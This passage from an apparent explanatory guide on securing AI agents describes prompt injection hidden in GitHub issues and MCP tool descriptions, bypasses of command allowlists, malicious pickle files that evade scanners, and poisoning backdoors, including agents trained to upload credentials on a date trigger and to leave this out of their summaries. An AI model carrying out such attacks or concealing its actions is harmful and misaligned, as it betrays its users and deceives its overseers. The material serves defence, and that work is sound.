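Some coding assistants run on a server and take their work from a project's GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests. Almost anyone can post an issue on a public project. The 2025 IBM Research tests included a commercial assistant of this type, and Eykholt and colleagues used it to gain access to far more than the project itself.

A developer started the assistant by adding a special tag to an issue. The assistant received the issue's text, all the comments and a copy of the repository. Several agents looked for the cause of the bug, and a vote or another model chose the best answer. If the developer wanted a fix, more agents wrote one and the assistant offered it for review.

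The testers considered two kinds of attacker, contributors and owners. A contributor can read the code and post issues but can't change anything, and has to wait for an owner to tag the issue. An owner can change the repository, tag issues and put harmful files where the assistant will read them. Owners already control their own project, so they would attack the assistant to reach other people's projects or the server.

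Contributors had enough access to do damage. When an issue contained an error message that didn't match the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct. A contributor could therefore invent an error and get the assistant to change its own copy of the code to match, which influenced the repair it proposed. The assistant also explained in detail why an attempt had failed, so an attacker could practise on their own project first.

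The owner who tags the issue is supposed to notice if something is wrong. But GitHub lets people format issues with simple symbols, and the testers hid their instructions in a link with no visible text. The owner saw an ordinary bug report with some blank space on the web page, while the assistant read the unformatted text, which included the instructions.

The assistant's developers told the testers that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But a user can't meaningfully consent to instructions that the page hides. The owner also tagged the issue before the assistant had done anything, and so approved the task without knowing which commands it would involve.

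The second safeguard was a list of permitted shell commands, taken from those the assistant had often used in benchmark tests. The developers left out commands they considered dangerous and also banned certain options. The safeguard failed because some permitted commands, including one for finding files and one for editing text, have little-known features that start other programs. The check also stopped as soon as it matched a permitted command, so an attacker could add a forbidden command after it.

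The testers used this to open a connection from the assistant's server to a machine they controlled. From there, they could reach cloud storage with copies of other customers' registered repositories. A stranger who could only post a bug report on one project could therefore have read another project's private code. The monitoring system didn't raise an alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

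Eykholt and colleagues had the assistant's code and a diagram of its infrastructure, which sped up their work, though they believe a determined attacker could have managed without either. They tested a copy of the system isolated from real customers. The paper doesn't give success rates.

To see whether agents had improved since then, they reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through messaging apps. They found that its February 2026 version had much more protection than the two products from 2025. OpenClaw restricted who could talk to it, ran many tools in containers and scanned add-ons for harmful code. But the rules for permitted tools were set at several levels and could override one another, so users could easily misconfigure them. The main session also ran outside a sandbox by default, with the user's permissions. An injection could therefore, at least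 in theory, make OpenClaw rewrite its own settings and turn off its protections, as Copilot had been able to do.

OpenClaw is a different type of product from the first two, which Eykholt and colleagues didn't retest. They argue that OpenClaw is representative because companies often copy ideas or code from such projects. Their review suggests that developers have added defences while also giving agents more power over the machine.

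### From an issue to a release

An automated build system tests and publishes a program whenever somebody changes its repository. The pump company's build system needs credentials to publish a new version of the invoice agent to Foundry. Goel warns that an agent can bypass even a well-made sandbox by starting a build, because the build runs outside the sandbox with greater permissions. The agent may also be able to read the build's logs, where an error message can contain a key.

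Some teams put a coding agent inside the build system, for example to sort new issues. The security company Aikido tested such setups on GitHub. CyberScoop reports that with one Claude setting, an attacker who could start the automated job could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. This worked even when Claude found the attacker's text with its own tools instead of receiving it directly from the job. Aikido said it had seen similar problems in many well-known repositories, but outsiders can't check how many because it withheld some of its evidence while companies made repairs.

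The pump company can let an agent sort issues without giving that job a token that can change code. A separate job, which never reads text from strangers, can publish the agent after a person has reviewed the exact change.

### MCP servers as suppliers of code and text

An MCP server can affect a developer's machine by running code on it or by sending text to the coding assistant. The assistant starts a local server as a program on the developer's laptop. Datadog Security Labs showed that a malicious project could define a local server for Codex that ran as soon as the developer opened the project, even if Codex never used the server's tools. A remote server runs on someone else's machine and normally sends only text, such as tool descriptions and results.

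That text can still do harm. Suppose the developer connects her assistant to a server that offers a currency converter. The tool's description could contain an instruction to read the project's password file first and include its contents in the request. She sees a tool called "convert currency" in a menu and may never read the full description. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, also list tool shadowing, in which one server interferes with another's tools. For instance, it could offer a tool with a nearly identical name so that the model calls the wrong one.

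The operator can also change the server's descriptions after the developer has checked them. Pluto Security found that Copilot Studio fetched new descriptions in every session, and the same risk applies here. But a developer who writes her own agent can save the descriptions she approved and reject any that differ.

Cursor had a related flaw in its MCP server settings. BeyondMachines' *Cursor IDE vulnerability enables persistent code execution through AI plugin trust bypass* explains that attackers could use a malicious configuration to run code repeatedly, and advises companies to review MCP configuration files as they would critical code. Version 1.3 fixed the flaw.

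A remote server could also run code on the developer's machine if the coding assistant handles the server's replies unsafely. OpenCode, an open-source coding assistant, had such a flaw on Windows, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026). When a developer connected to an MCP server, the server sent a sign-in web address. OpenCode passed that address to a Windows command program, which treated part of it as a command. The security company Pillar found the flaw in its own research, and the article doesn't mention any attacks that used it.

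Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, said that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, the set of attacks it tries to prevent. It still fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33 on 28 September, but didn't publish an advisory. In October, OpenCode users were affected by a breach in which an older system behind its Console service exposed AI model keys they had stored there. Pillar says the breach was unrelated to the MCP flaw. The pump company could remove the flaw with an update, but after the breach it would have to replace its keys.

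### When a framework runs what the model writes

Frameworks can have the same weakness as Flowise's CSV Agent. LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, once included a component called LLMMathChain for answering arithmetic questions. Language models make mistakes with long calculations, so the component had the model turn the question into Python code, ran the code and returned the result. Nothing limited the code to arithmetic, so an attacker could phrase a question that made the model write a different program, and LLMMathChain would run it. The flaw, CVE-2023-29374, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

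This flaw is from 2023, but developers still make the same mistake in their own tools. Zhang and colleagues found agents already in production with calculators that run whatever text they receive as code. The pump company's developer could easily write one to work out interest on late payments. It would be safer for her to write the formula herself and have the tool accept the amount, interest rate and number of days as separate numbers, so that the model never supplies code.

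### What a scan before release can find

Agent Audit, the free scanner that Zhang and colleagues built, looks for mistakes like this without running the agent. It treats certain values as untrusted, including the inputs to a tool and the model's output, and traces them through the Python code. If an untrusted value reaches an operation that runs code, starts a command or queries a database, the scanner reports it. It also searches for keys left in files and checks MCP settings for problems such as access to too many folders.

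The scanner gives each finding a confidence score, starting at 0.90 for a suspicious operation inside a tool. If the code appears to clean the input first, the scanner multiplies the score by 0.20. The result, 0.18, is below the 0.30 cutoff, so the scanner hides the finding. This reduces false alarms but could also hide a real flaw, because the scanner counts even a type check as cleaning, and harmful text would pass a check that the value is text.

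The researchers tested Agent Audit on 22 samples in which experts had marked 42 vulnerabilities. Some were copies of published flaws, including the one in LLMMathChain, and others followed patterns from real agents. The scanner found 40 of the 42, a recall of 95 per cent. It missed a key in a text document and a background program with too many permissions. It also raised six false alarms, mostly about safe MCP settings, so 40 of its 46 warnings were correct.

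Semgrep, a scanner for many programming languages, found 10 of the 42 vulnerabilities with no false alarms, but it found only one of the 12 exposed credentials and none of the problems in MCP settings. Bandit, a scanner for Python, found 11 vulnerabilities, also with no false alarms. Its stated recall of 29.7 per cent isn't directly comparable with the others because the published counts for Bandit add up to only 37 vulnerabilities. Against all 42, its recall would be 26 per cent.

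The comparison favours Agent Audit because the same people created the scanner and the test. They knew which kinds of flaw to include and had written rules for most of them. The test set is also small, so even if its 42 flaws had been a random sample of real ones, finding 40 would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 84 to 99 per cent. The result is decent evidence that general scanners miss problems specific to agents, but the pump company can't use it to predict what share of its own flaws Agent Audit would catch.

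Agent Audit scans a 22,000-line project in about a second, so the build system can run it on every change and stop a release if it finds something serious. But it follows a value only within one function, so it can lose track if the developer's code passes an email to a second function that runs a command. For JavaScript and TypeScript, it does only a simpler pattern search, and it doesn't test how the model responds to an injection.

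A scanner also has no information about the pump company's rules. In the developer's faulty invoice tool, the model supplies a supplier number and the tool returns that supplier's invoices. The database query may be written correctly, leaving the scanner nothing to report. Only someone who knows that suppliers mustn't see each other's invoices would think to test whether they can.

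## How can models, data and software packages be compromised before deployment?

A scanner like Agent Audit checks the code that the pump company's developer wrote, but not the model or packages that her agent depends on, which other people made. Suppose the company decides to keep its invoices on its own servers. The developer downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run, from Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. She tunes it by training it a little further on 3,000 old supplier emails and accounts staff's replies. She then builds it into a container with the packages it needs, evaluates it, puts the approved version in a registry (a store of versions ready for use) and releases it.

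An attacker could interfere at any of these steps.

| Step | What an attacker could change | Which check could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Download | The file could run code when it loads, or come from someone who took over the publisher's name | A rule that allows only data formats; a comparison with the exact version the developer chose |
| Training or tuning data | Extra examples could teach the model to misbehave when it meets a trigger | A record of who supplied each example, and a review that may still miss subtle ones |
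| Build | A package could steal passwords and keys | Fixed package versions; limits on outbound connections |
| Evaluation | Someone could alter the tests or the results, and a hidden trigger could stay inactive during honest tests | A second run on a separate machine; checks on the model's tool calls |
| Registry | Someone could replace the approved files | A signature on the list of approved files |
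| Release | Someone could put an unapproved version into service | A second person's approval; a signature check when the model loads |

A maker who picks a model from the list in Copilot Studio leaves nearly all of this to Microsoft and the model's developer and can check very little of it herself.

### Model files that run code

Many model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and Python runs them when a program loads the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of risky instruction, which import a function, call it or alter an existing object. Genuine models need some of these, but an attacker can use the same instructions to import a function that runs operating system commands and call it with a command of their own. The command runs while the model is loading, before anyone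 queries it.

The safetensors format stores a model's numerical weights with their names and dimensions but no executable code, so loading a file in this format doesn't run code supplied by the publisher. GGUF, another common format, also restricts files to data. Neither format verifies that the weights are trustworthy or secures the other files in the download. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a model on Hugging Face also includes configuration files and code.

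Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues studied 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3 per cent. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and one file had 7.2 million downloads a month. Publishers who switch to safetensors often leave the unsafe pickle file beside the new one, according to *PickleBall* (2025), so developers should set their loading programs to accept only safetensors.

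Attackers have used the pickle format on Hugging Face. JFrog reported in 2024 that malicious models there had targeted data scientists with a hidden backdoor, and ReversingLabs reported malicious models on the site in 2025. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites both reports. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports that investigators have identified numerous malicious repositories that used pickle files for phishing.

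Qin and colleagues analyze one malicious file from a repository called bsidesSF-gordon-ramsey. Loading the file produced 258 recorded steps. In the two that mattered, the file imported eval, a function that runs text as Python code, and called it on text the attacker had written. BSidesSF is a security conference, so somebody may have made the file as a demonstration.

### Why scanners miss malicious files

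Hugging Face scans pickle files with PickleScan. Qin and colleagues tested it alongside two other tools, ModelScan and Fickling, and found several ways for an attack to evade detection.

A model file can be an archive that contains pickle instructions. If the scanner checks a different place for them than the program that loads the model, it misses the instructions that will run. None of the three scanners could examine the seven test files that used this technique. The company should treat any file that can't be scanned as having failed the check.

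An attacker can also hide which function a file will call. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table. A malicious file can first change the table so that a harmless-looking number leads to a function that runs commands. ModelScan reported no problem with either test file of this kind. PickleScan raised an alarm because it didn't recognise the function that changed the table, but it didn't identify the command function the file would reach.

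Scanners mostly rely on lists of safe and dangerous functions, but genuine and malicious models may use the same functions, so scanners raise false alarms and miss some malicious models. PickleScan flagged 177 of the 697 harmless models it scanned, and Fickling flagged almost all of those it could read. All 21 files in the study that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" proved harmless on inspection. Developers who see many false alarms may stop reading the warnings.

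Model file formats other than pickle can also run code. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 38 per cent of 13,466 files saved by unsafe methods, mainly because it looked only for pickle. Hugging Face has since added scanners from other companies, so that figure is probably out of date.

DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, finds the instructions the same way the real loading program does and records the risky steps without running them. A language model then checks whether those steps are consistent with rebuilding a model. In the team's test, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of 959 harmless ones. The team assembled the test themselves and included attacks they had discovered, so DITTO may do worse against new ones. Its language model also processes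 text that an attacker partly wrote, so it might be open to prompt injection.

A restricted loader is stricter and refuses any function outside an approved list. One such loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. It is simpler for the pump company to refuse pickle files altogether, since about nine in ten of the repositories that Qin and colleagues studied had none.

### Reused model names

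Programs usually request a model by a name that combines the publisher's account name with the model's title. If the publisher deletes the account, someone else can register the same account name and upload a different model under the same title. Any program that still uses the old name then downloads the new model. Unit 42 calls this Model Namespace Reuse.

The same can happen when a publisher moves a model to another account. Requests for the old name still work after the move, so users have no reason to update their programs. If an attacker later registers the old account name, those requests lead to the attacker's model. SC Media notes that this may attract less suspicion because the model is never unavailable.

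Unit 42 found that the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry included models whose original accounts no longer existed. In a test described by SecurityWeek, the researchers registered the missing account for a model that Vertex AI still listed as verified, then uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to their server. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the environment that hosted it. They also demonstrated the attack on Azure AI Foundry, and Unit 42 says that thousands of open-source projects had the same weakness.

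Palo Alto Networks told Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face about the findings. SC Media reports that Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have deleted their accounts. A deleted account can still go unnoticed for up to a day, and the scan doesn't protect companies that download models directly from Hugging Face.

The developer can protect herself by requesting an exact version of the model. Each model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, and Git gives every saved version an identifier calculated from its contents. An attacker who takes over the model's name can't give altered files the same identifier, so the download fails, alerting her to the change. She should also keep a copy in the company's registry in case the publisher deletes the original.

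### Poisoned training data

A model from the right publisher, in a safe format, can still have learned something harmful. In data poisoning, an attacker adds material to a model's training data, usually to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a date.

Developers train large models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of this text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the model developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

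The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Larger models received more clean text, but the researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents regardless of model size. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. If the attack worked, the model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The researchers chose this mostly harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training.

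They repeated each combination three times, for 72 models in all. With 100 documents the attack failed, but 250 were enough at every size. The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), so the poisoned share of the largest model's 260 billion tokens was:

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

A larger training set therefore doesn't weaken the effect of poisoned examples, contrary to what people had assumed. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, because the number of poisoned examples mattered most.

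However, the result doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a commercial agent steal passwords. Producing gibberish is much simpler than choosing a tool and calling it correctly. Developers also train models further before release to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive that training. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

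### From gibberish to commands

A follow-up in October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), addressed both gaps. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands. The attack aimed to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The team included Anthropic researchers and members of its fellowship programme.

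One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic". A path like that could occur naturally on a company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't need to send the agent anything.

Most of the poisoned documents that worked stated the rule in ordinary prose. One looked like a programmer's note about a routine repair and mentioned that a certain path now required the download. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent worked far less well, although they showed the exact behaviour the attacker wanted. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose taught the model a supposed fact, which clean training didn't correct.

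When poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, the backdoor survived the clean training. The researchers ran each request 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the harmful command at least once:

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

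These percentages are higher than the chance that a single request goes wrong. An average chance of about 8 per cent per attempt could produce the 92.7 per cent result. Even that rate would be serious for an agent that handles hundreds of requests a day.

The amount of poison is a more important qualification. A share of 0.1 per cent meant about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish study. With 2,500 documents and the rare-character trigger, the largest model produced the command for 1.4 per cent of requests over 32 attempts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with more poison scored lower, so chance probably played a part. The researchers didn't test the file-path trigger at these lower rates.

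The attack succeeded more often on larger models in this study, but commercial models are far larger than 4 billion parameters and are trained differently. The experiment still shows that later training on clean data can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, even one that runs commands.

### A backdoor from the model's publisher

The publisher of an open-weight model can install a backdoor with much less effort, because it controls all of the tuning. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) demonstrated this with two models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The agents did what the user asked when the system date was before 2026, and usually still did so when it was 2026, but then added a command that uploaded the user's credentials.

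The harmful command appeared in at least 99.6 per cent of the triggered tests. In the main test, the agents' replies never mentioned it, because the researchers had trained them on replies that left it out. A user who reads only the agent's summary would therefore see nothing wrong. An original model without this training, when shown the same upload, mentioned it more than 90 per cent of the time.

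The poisoned versions of the larger model also scored about the same as the original across 18 benchmarks. If the pump company's developer had chosen her model by its scores and tested it in 2025, she would have deployed it without seeing the upload. She could have set the test machine's clock forward, but an attacker could use a different trigger.

Pallakonda and colleagues ran 161 training experiments to find out how much poisoned data the attack needed. It never worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the models often ran the harmful command without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice.

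This gives a rough idea of the risk in the pump company's 3,000 tuning emails. A supplier would need to have written a quarter of them to reach 750. The supplier controls only the incoming emails, whereas the poisoned examples in the study included the agent's tool calls. A contractor who prepares the whole data set could plant a backdoor more easily. The company should record where each example came from and have someone other than the contractor review a sample, especially the tool calls.

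### Searching for a trigger

Researchers have begun to look for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had been poisoned to produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. The scanner works best on fixed triggers and may miss triggers that depend on context.

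Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to identify a backdoor's trigger from a model's weights without running the model. The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. An attacker who knew about the method could train the model so that the trigger ranks lower in the method's results, and Khilar doesn't claim to have solved this problem.

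A company can also watch what the model does. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. It caught every harmful call in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones. However, all the harmful calls used the same upload command, so the test shows little about how the monitor would handle a different attack.

### The LiteLLM compromises

The software packages used with a model can be easier to attack than the model itself. LiteLLM, for example, is an open-source gateway that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. Machines that run it often hold keys for several of those providers.

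On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers believe the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's automated build system. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and the maintainers suspect that this exposed LiteLLM's publishing credentials. The attacker then uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's usual release process.

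Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) supports this account. It links the LiteLLM attack to a campaign that began with Trivy on 19 March and reached another Python package, telnyx, three days after LiteLLM.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. They searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running containers. They then encrypted this data and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.8 also installed a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malicious code could run even in a program that never used LiteLLM.

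Some victims may not have known they used LiteLLM. The maintainers warned that another package, such as an agent framework or an MCP server, could have installed it automatically. Customers who ran the official container image were not affected because it specified exact package versions, so it didn't fetch the new ones. Anyone who installed a malicious version had to replace every credential on the machine.

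LiteLLM paused releases for a week. It carried out a forensic review with the security firms Mandiant and Veria Labs, and rebuilt its release system to use isolated environments and short-lived credentials, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*. It also began signing its container images.

Seven months later, attackers succeeded again. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials and could load tools for controlling the machine remotely (LiteLLM, 2026). It reached the container registries as well as PyPI, so customers who had switched to containers after March weren't necessarily safe. Customers on the private enterprise release were not affected. LiteLLM acknowledged that its earlier improvements hadn't prevented the attack.

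### How model signing works

The October attack shows why a company needs to know exactly what a signature means. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification and tools for signing models. The basic method has four steps:

1. The publisher calculates a hash of every file in the model. A hash is a short fingerprint of the contents, and changing even one character gives a different result.
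2. The publisher puts the file names and hashes in a list.
3. The publisher signs the list with a private key, which only the publisher should have.
4. Before loading the model, the customer's program checks the signature with the matching public key, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. It refuses to load the model if a file has changed, is missing or doesn't appear on the list.

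Signing the whole list also stops an attacker from combining files from two genuine versions. An old configuration file might have a valid hash, but it wouldn't match the list for the new model. The check should happen when the model loads, because someone could replace a file between download and first use.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly these files and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. The publisher of a SilentCall model could give it a valid signature. The October version of LiteLLM was malicious before the release system signed it, so checking the signature would have falsely reassured customers.

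Customers also have to get the right public key. LiteLLM recommends fetching its key from one exact version of its repository, because someone with enough access could alter a named release. It replaced the key after the October attack and moved to keyless signing in November, where the release system proves its identity and receives a temporary certificate. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who controls the release system can still use it to sign releases.

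The pump company can add its own signature. After the developer and a colleague have approved the tuned model, the company signs the list of files, and its server accepts only models with that signature. This protects the approved version in the registry even if the publisher's account is later compromised.

### Build provenance and bills of materials

Build provenance is a signed record of how someone produced a piece of software, including the source code and build system they used. In March, the attacker uploaded packages that LiteLLM's build system hadn't made, so a customer who required a valid record would have rejected them. In October, the malicious version came from the genuine build system, so a record naming that system would probably have looked correct.

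LiteLLM's maintainers did something similar by hand after the March attack. They compared the contents of earlier releases with the source code and published hashes of the versions they had checked. They also announced plans for build provenance under the widely used SLSA framework and added OpenSSF Scorecard, which grades a project's security practices. This shows adoption by only one project, after an attack. It is unclear how many model publishers provide signatures or provenance that their customers check.

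A bill of materials lists every component of a product. It makes a malicious package quicker to find, though it can't stop one. On 24 March, the pump company would have wanted to know within minutes whether any of its agents contained LiteLLM 1.82.7, whether directly or through another package. For a model, the list should also name the original model, its exact version and the tuning data. If researchers find a backdoor in the original, the company can see which of its tuned models inherited it.

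### Fixed versions and release rights

The developer can list the exact version and hash of every package, a practice called pinning. Her build system then installs the same files each time and ignores new releases until she changes the list. Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's container image in March. Waiting a day before accepting any new release would also have kept out that month's malicious packages, which PyPI quarantined within the hour.

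But a fixed delay could leave a server exposed when attackers move as quickly as they did against Langflow. The company could delay routine updates but let someone approve an urgent security fix sooner, once they have checked that the announcement came from the maintainers.

Using fewer packages reduces the risk of installing a compromised one. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including one from the model developer Mistral AI. LiteLLM wasn't exposed because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of through that package.

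The pump company should also keep release credentials away from its security scanners, as it would from an agent that sorts issues. LiteLLM separated its testing, scanning and release environments after March (LiteLLM, *security townhall updates*, 2026). The pump company can give its release job a credential that expires within minutes, and a second person should approve the exact hashes before the job starts. Then neither the developer nor someone who has taken over her laptop can release a changed model alone.

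## What is exposed when models and agents run in the cloud?

The pump company now has a signed, approved model but no graphics processors, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. It can rent machines that have them. It can also drop its own model and send each request to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or hand the whole agent to a managed service such as Microsoft Foundry or Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. All three options use another company's machines, but what a thief could steal depends on the option.

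| Target | Calling a provider's model | Own model on rented machines | Agent in a managed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access keys | The key to the model, which usually works from any machine | Keys to the cloud account and to the model server, if it has any | Temporary credentials that the service gives the agent |
| Computing time | Model calls billed to the company | Rented processors | Model calls and sessions for running code |
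| Prompts and logs | With the provider, and in the company's own records | On the rented machines | In the service's logs and the agent's memory |
| Weights | Stay with the provider | The company's tuned weights | Usually stay with the provider |
| The agent's cloud identity | None, because the agent runs elsewhere | The account attached to the machine | The agent's service account, sometimes with broad default permissions |

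### Stolen access to models

A stolen key to a model is easy to sell because the buyer needs nothing else from the victim. Security researchers call the use of someone else's paid access LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes break-ins that Mandiant investigated this year. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes the report's figures of more than $100,000 in charges in a single day and up to $1 million in total before the victim cut off the thieves.

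Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in costs, or roughly $2,000 a minute. Each call cost about $2 on average, so the people using the stolen access were probably sending long documents or choosing the most expensive models.

The attacker was supplying Jet Night, a service that sells supposedly unlimited access to the best models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250, and Google infers that Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. The service has announced several outages, which probably happened because victims noticed the theft and cancelled their keys.

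Thieves find some keys in public GitHub repositories, where developers have left them by mistake. One group tested such keys with requests too small to set off an alert. More often, the thieves began with a stolen cloud credential. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 used a misconfigured service account key, and also ran a fake sign-up page where visitors pasted text containing an active access token. The token let the group skip the password and the second proof of identity.

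Once inside, attackers looked for more credentials and created their own accounts, including one disguised as a tool for reducing bills. One attacker turned an ordinary key into an administrator's credentials by exploiting a flaw (CVE-2026-40217) in LiteLLM, the gateway whose packages attackers had poisoned in March and October.

In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off until the intruders switched them on. A company can therefore receive a large bill for a service that none of its staff use. It should watch for new AI services in its cloud accounts as well as for unusual use of existing ones.

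Mandiant's cases come from companies that ask for help after an attack, so they probably lean towards the largest losses, and they don't show how common such thefts are. Infosecurity Magazine was already reporting a surge in LLMjacking in 2024. The trade has since become more specialised, with some groups breaking in and others, which Google calls LLM Mixers, pooling the stolen access and selling subscriptions to it.

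### Model servers without a password

Suppose the pump company's developer rents a machine and installs vLLM, an open-source inference server (a program that loads a model and answers requests). She gives it a public address so she can test it from home, and doesn't set up authentication because she only needs it for a week. A thief can then use the model without stealing a key.

According to *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, a stranger could use such a server's expensive processors and copy or tamper with its model. A settings file left on a public web address might also reveal the keys that the company running the server uses for other AI services.

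Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, measured how much attention open servers attract. They work for Pillar Security, which put decoys online and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. They describe a chain of three steps:

1. Bots search the internet for AI servers. The attackers also use Shodan and Censys, which are search engines for machines connected to the internet.
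2. Two to eight hours later, on average, computers linked to a service called silver.inc try the server. They send made-up keys, list the available models and judge the quality of the answers.
3. The service resells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price.

Sysdig also describes silver.inc as a marketplace that sells stolen access through Telegram and Discord. At the speed Pillar measured, the developer's week of testing would be more than long enough for someone to find her server.

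Not all of the 35,000 sessions came from silver.inc. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from what Pillar considers a separate group, which was looking for MCP servers. An open MCP server can be worse than an open model because it may give attackers access to files, databases or a shell. Cohen and Fogel infer the link between the scanning and silver.inc partly from timing. Pillar sells tools for finding exposed servers. Its count is good evidence that attackers are searching, but attacks on decoys can't show how many real companies have left a server open.

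Requiring credentials for every request would stop this kind of opportunistic attack. The developer could also keep the server on a private network and connect to it through the company's VPN, an encrypted link for staff working remotely.

A company may not know it has such a server. Yang and colleagues explain that ordinary security scanners lack descriptions of much AI software and have trouble with its version numbers. The inference server llama.cpp uses build labels such as "b7824", which a scanner can't easily compare with a list of vulnerable versions. Reading the source code doesn't help either, because a program with no faults can still run without a password.

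Tencent's free scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, uses different methods for different parts of an agent. It checks servers against more than 1,400 fixed rules covering over 75 products. For MCP servers, it uses a language model to examine the code or the tool descriptions. It tests a finished agent by holding a conversation with it and trying to make it misbehave, and it tests the model by running many attacks and counting how often they work. The fixed rules are fast and give the same result each time, but a match based only on a version number shows just that a flaw may be present. A successful test request can confirm that the server responds to requests from strangers.

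A password on the server's public interface doesn't protect its internal connections. A large model may need several processors or machines, which pass messages to each other. If the server sends those messages as Python pickle data, a malicious message can run code on the machine that receives it, just as a model file can when a program loads it. Anyone who can reach that internal connection may be able to take over the server without querying the model. Developers can avoid this by using a data-only message format, and customers should keep such connections off any network that outsiders can reach.

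Shared graphics processors add another risk. Several customers' containers may run on one machine and depend on the same driver and the same software for accessing the processor. Some of that software has extensive permissions on the machine, so a flaw in it could let code in one customer's container reach the machine and then other customers' containers. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine offers stronger protection because customers then don't share an operating system. For sensitive work, a company can pay for a machine that no other customer uses.

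### A service account with too much access

A service account is an account for a program instead of a person. On a cloud machine, the program usually gets its credentials from a metadata service, which answers requests from that machine at an internal web address, so the developer doesn't have to store a password in the code. But anyone who can make the machine send a request to that address and can read the reply can also get the credentials.

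Unit 42's *Double Agents* shows what this can expose on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI applications. Google divides a customer's resources into projects. By default, an agent ran with the permissions of a service account that Google created and managed for that project. The researchers used their own project for the test:

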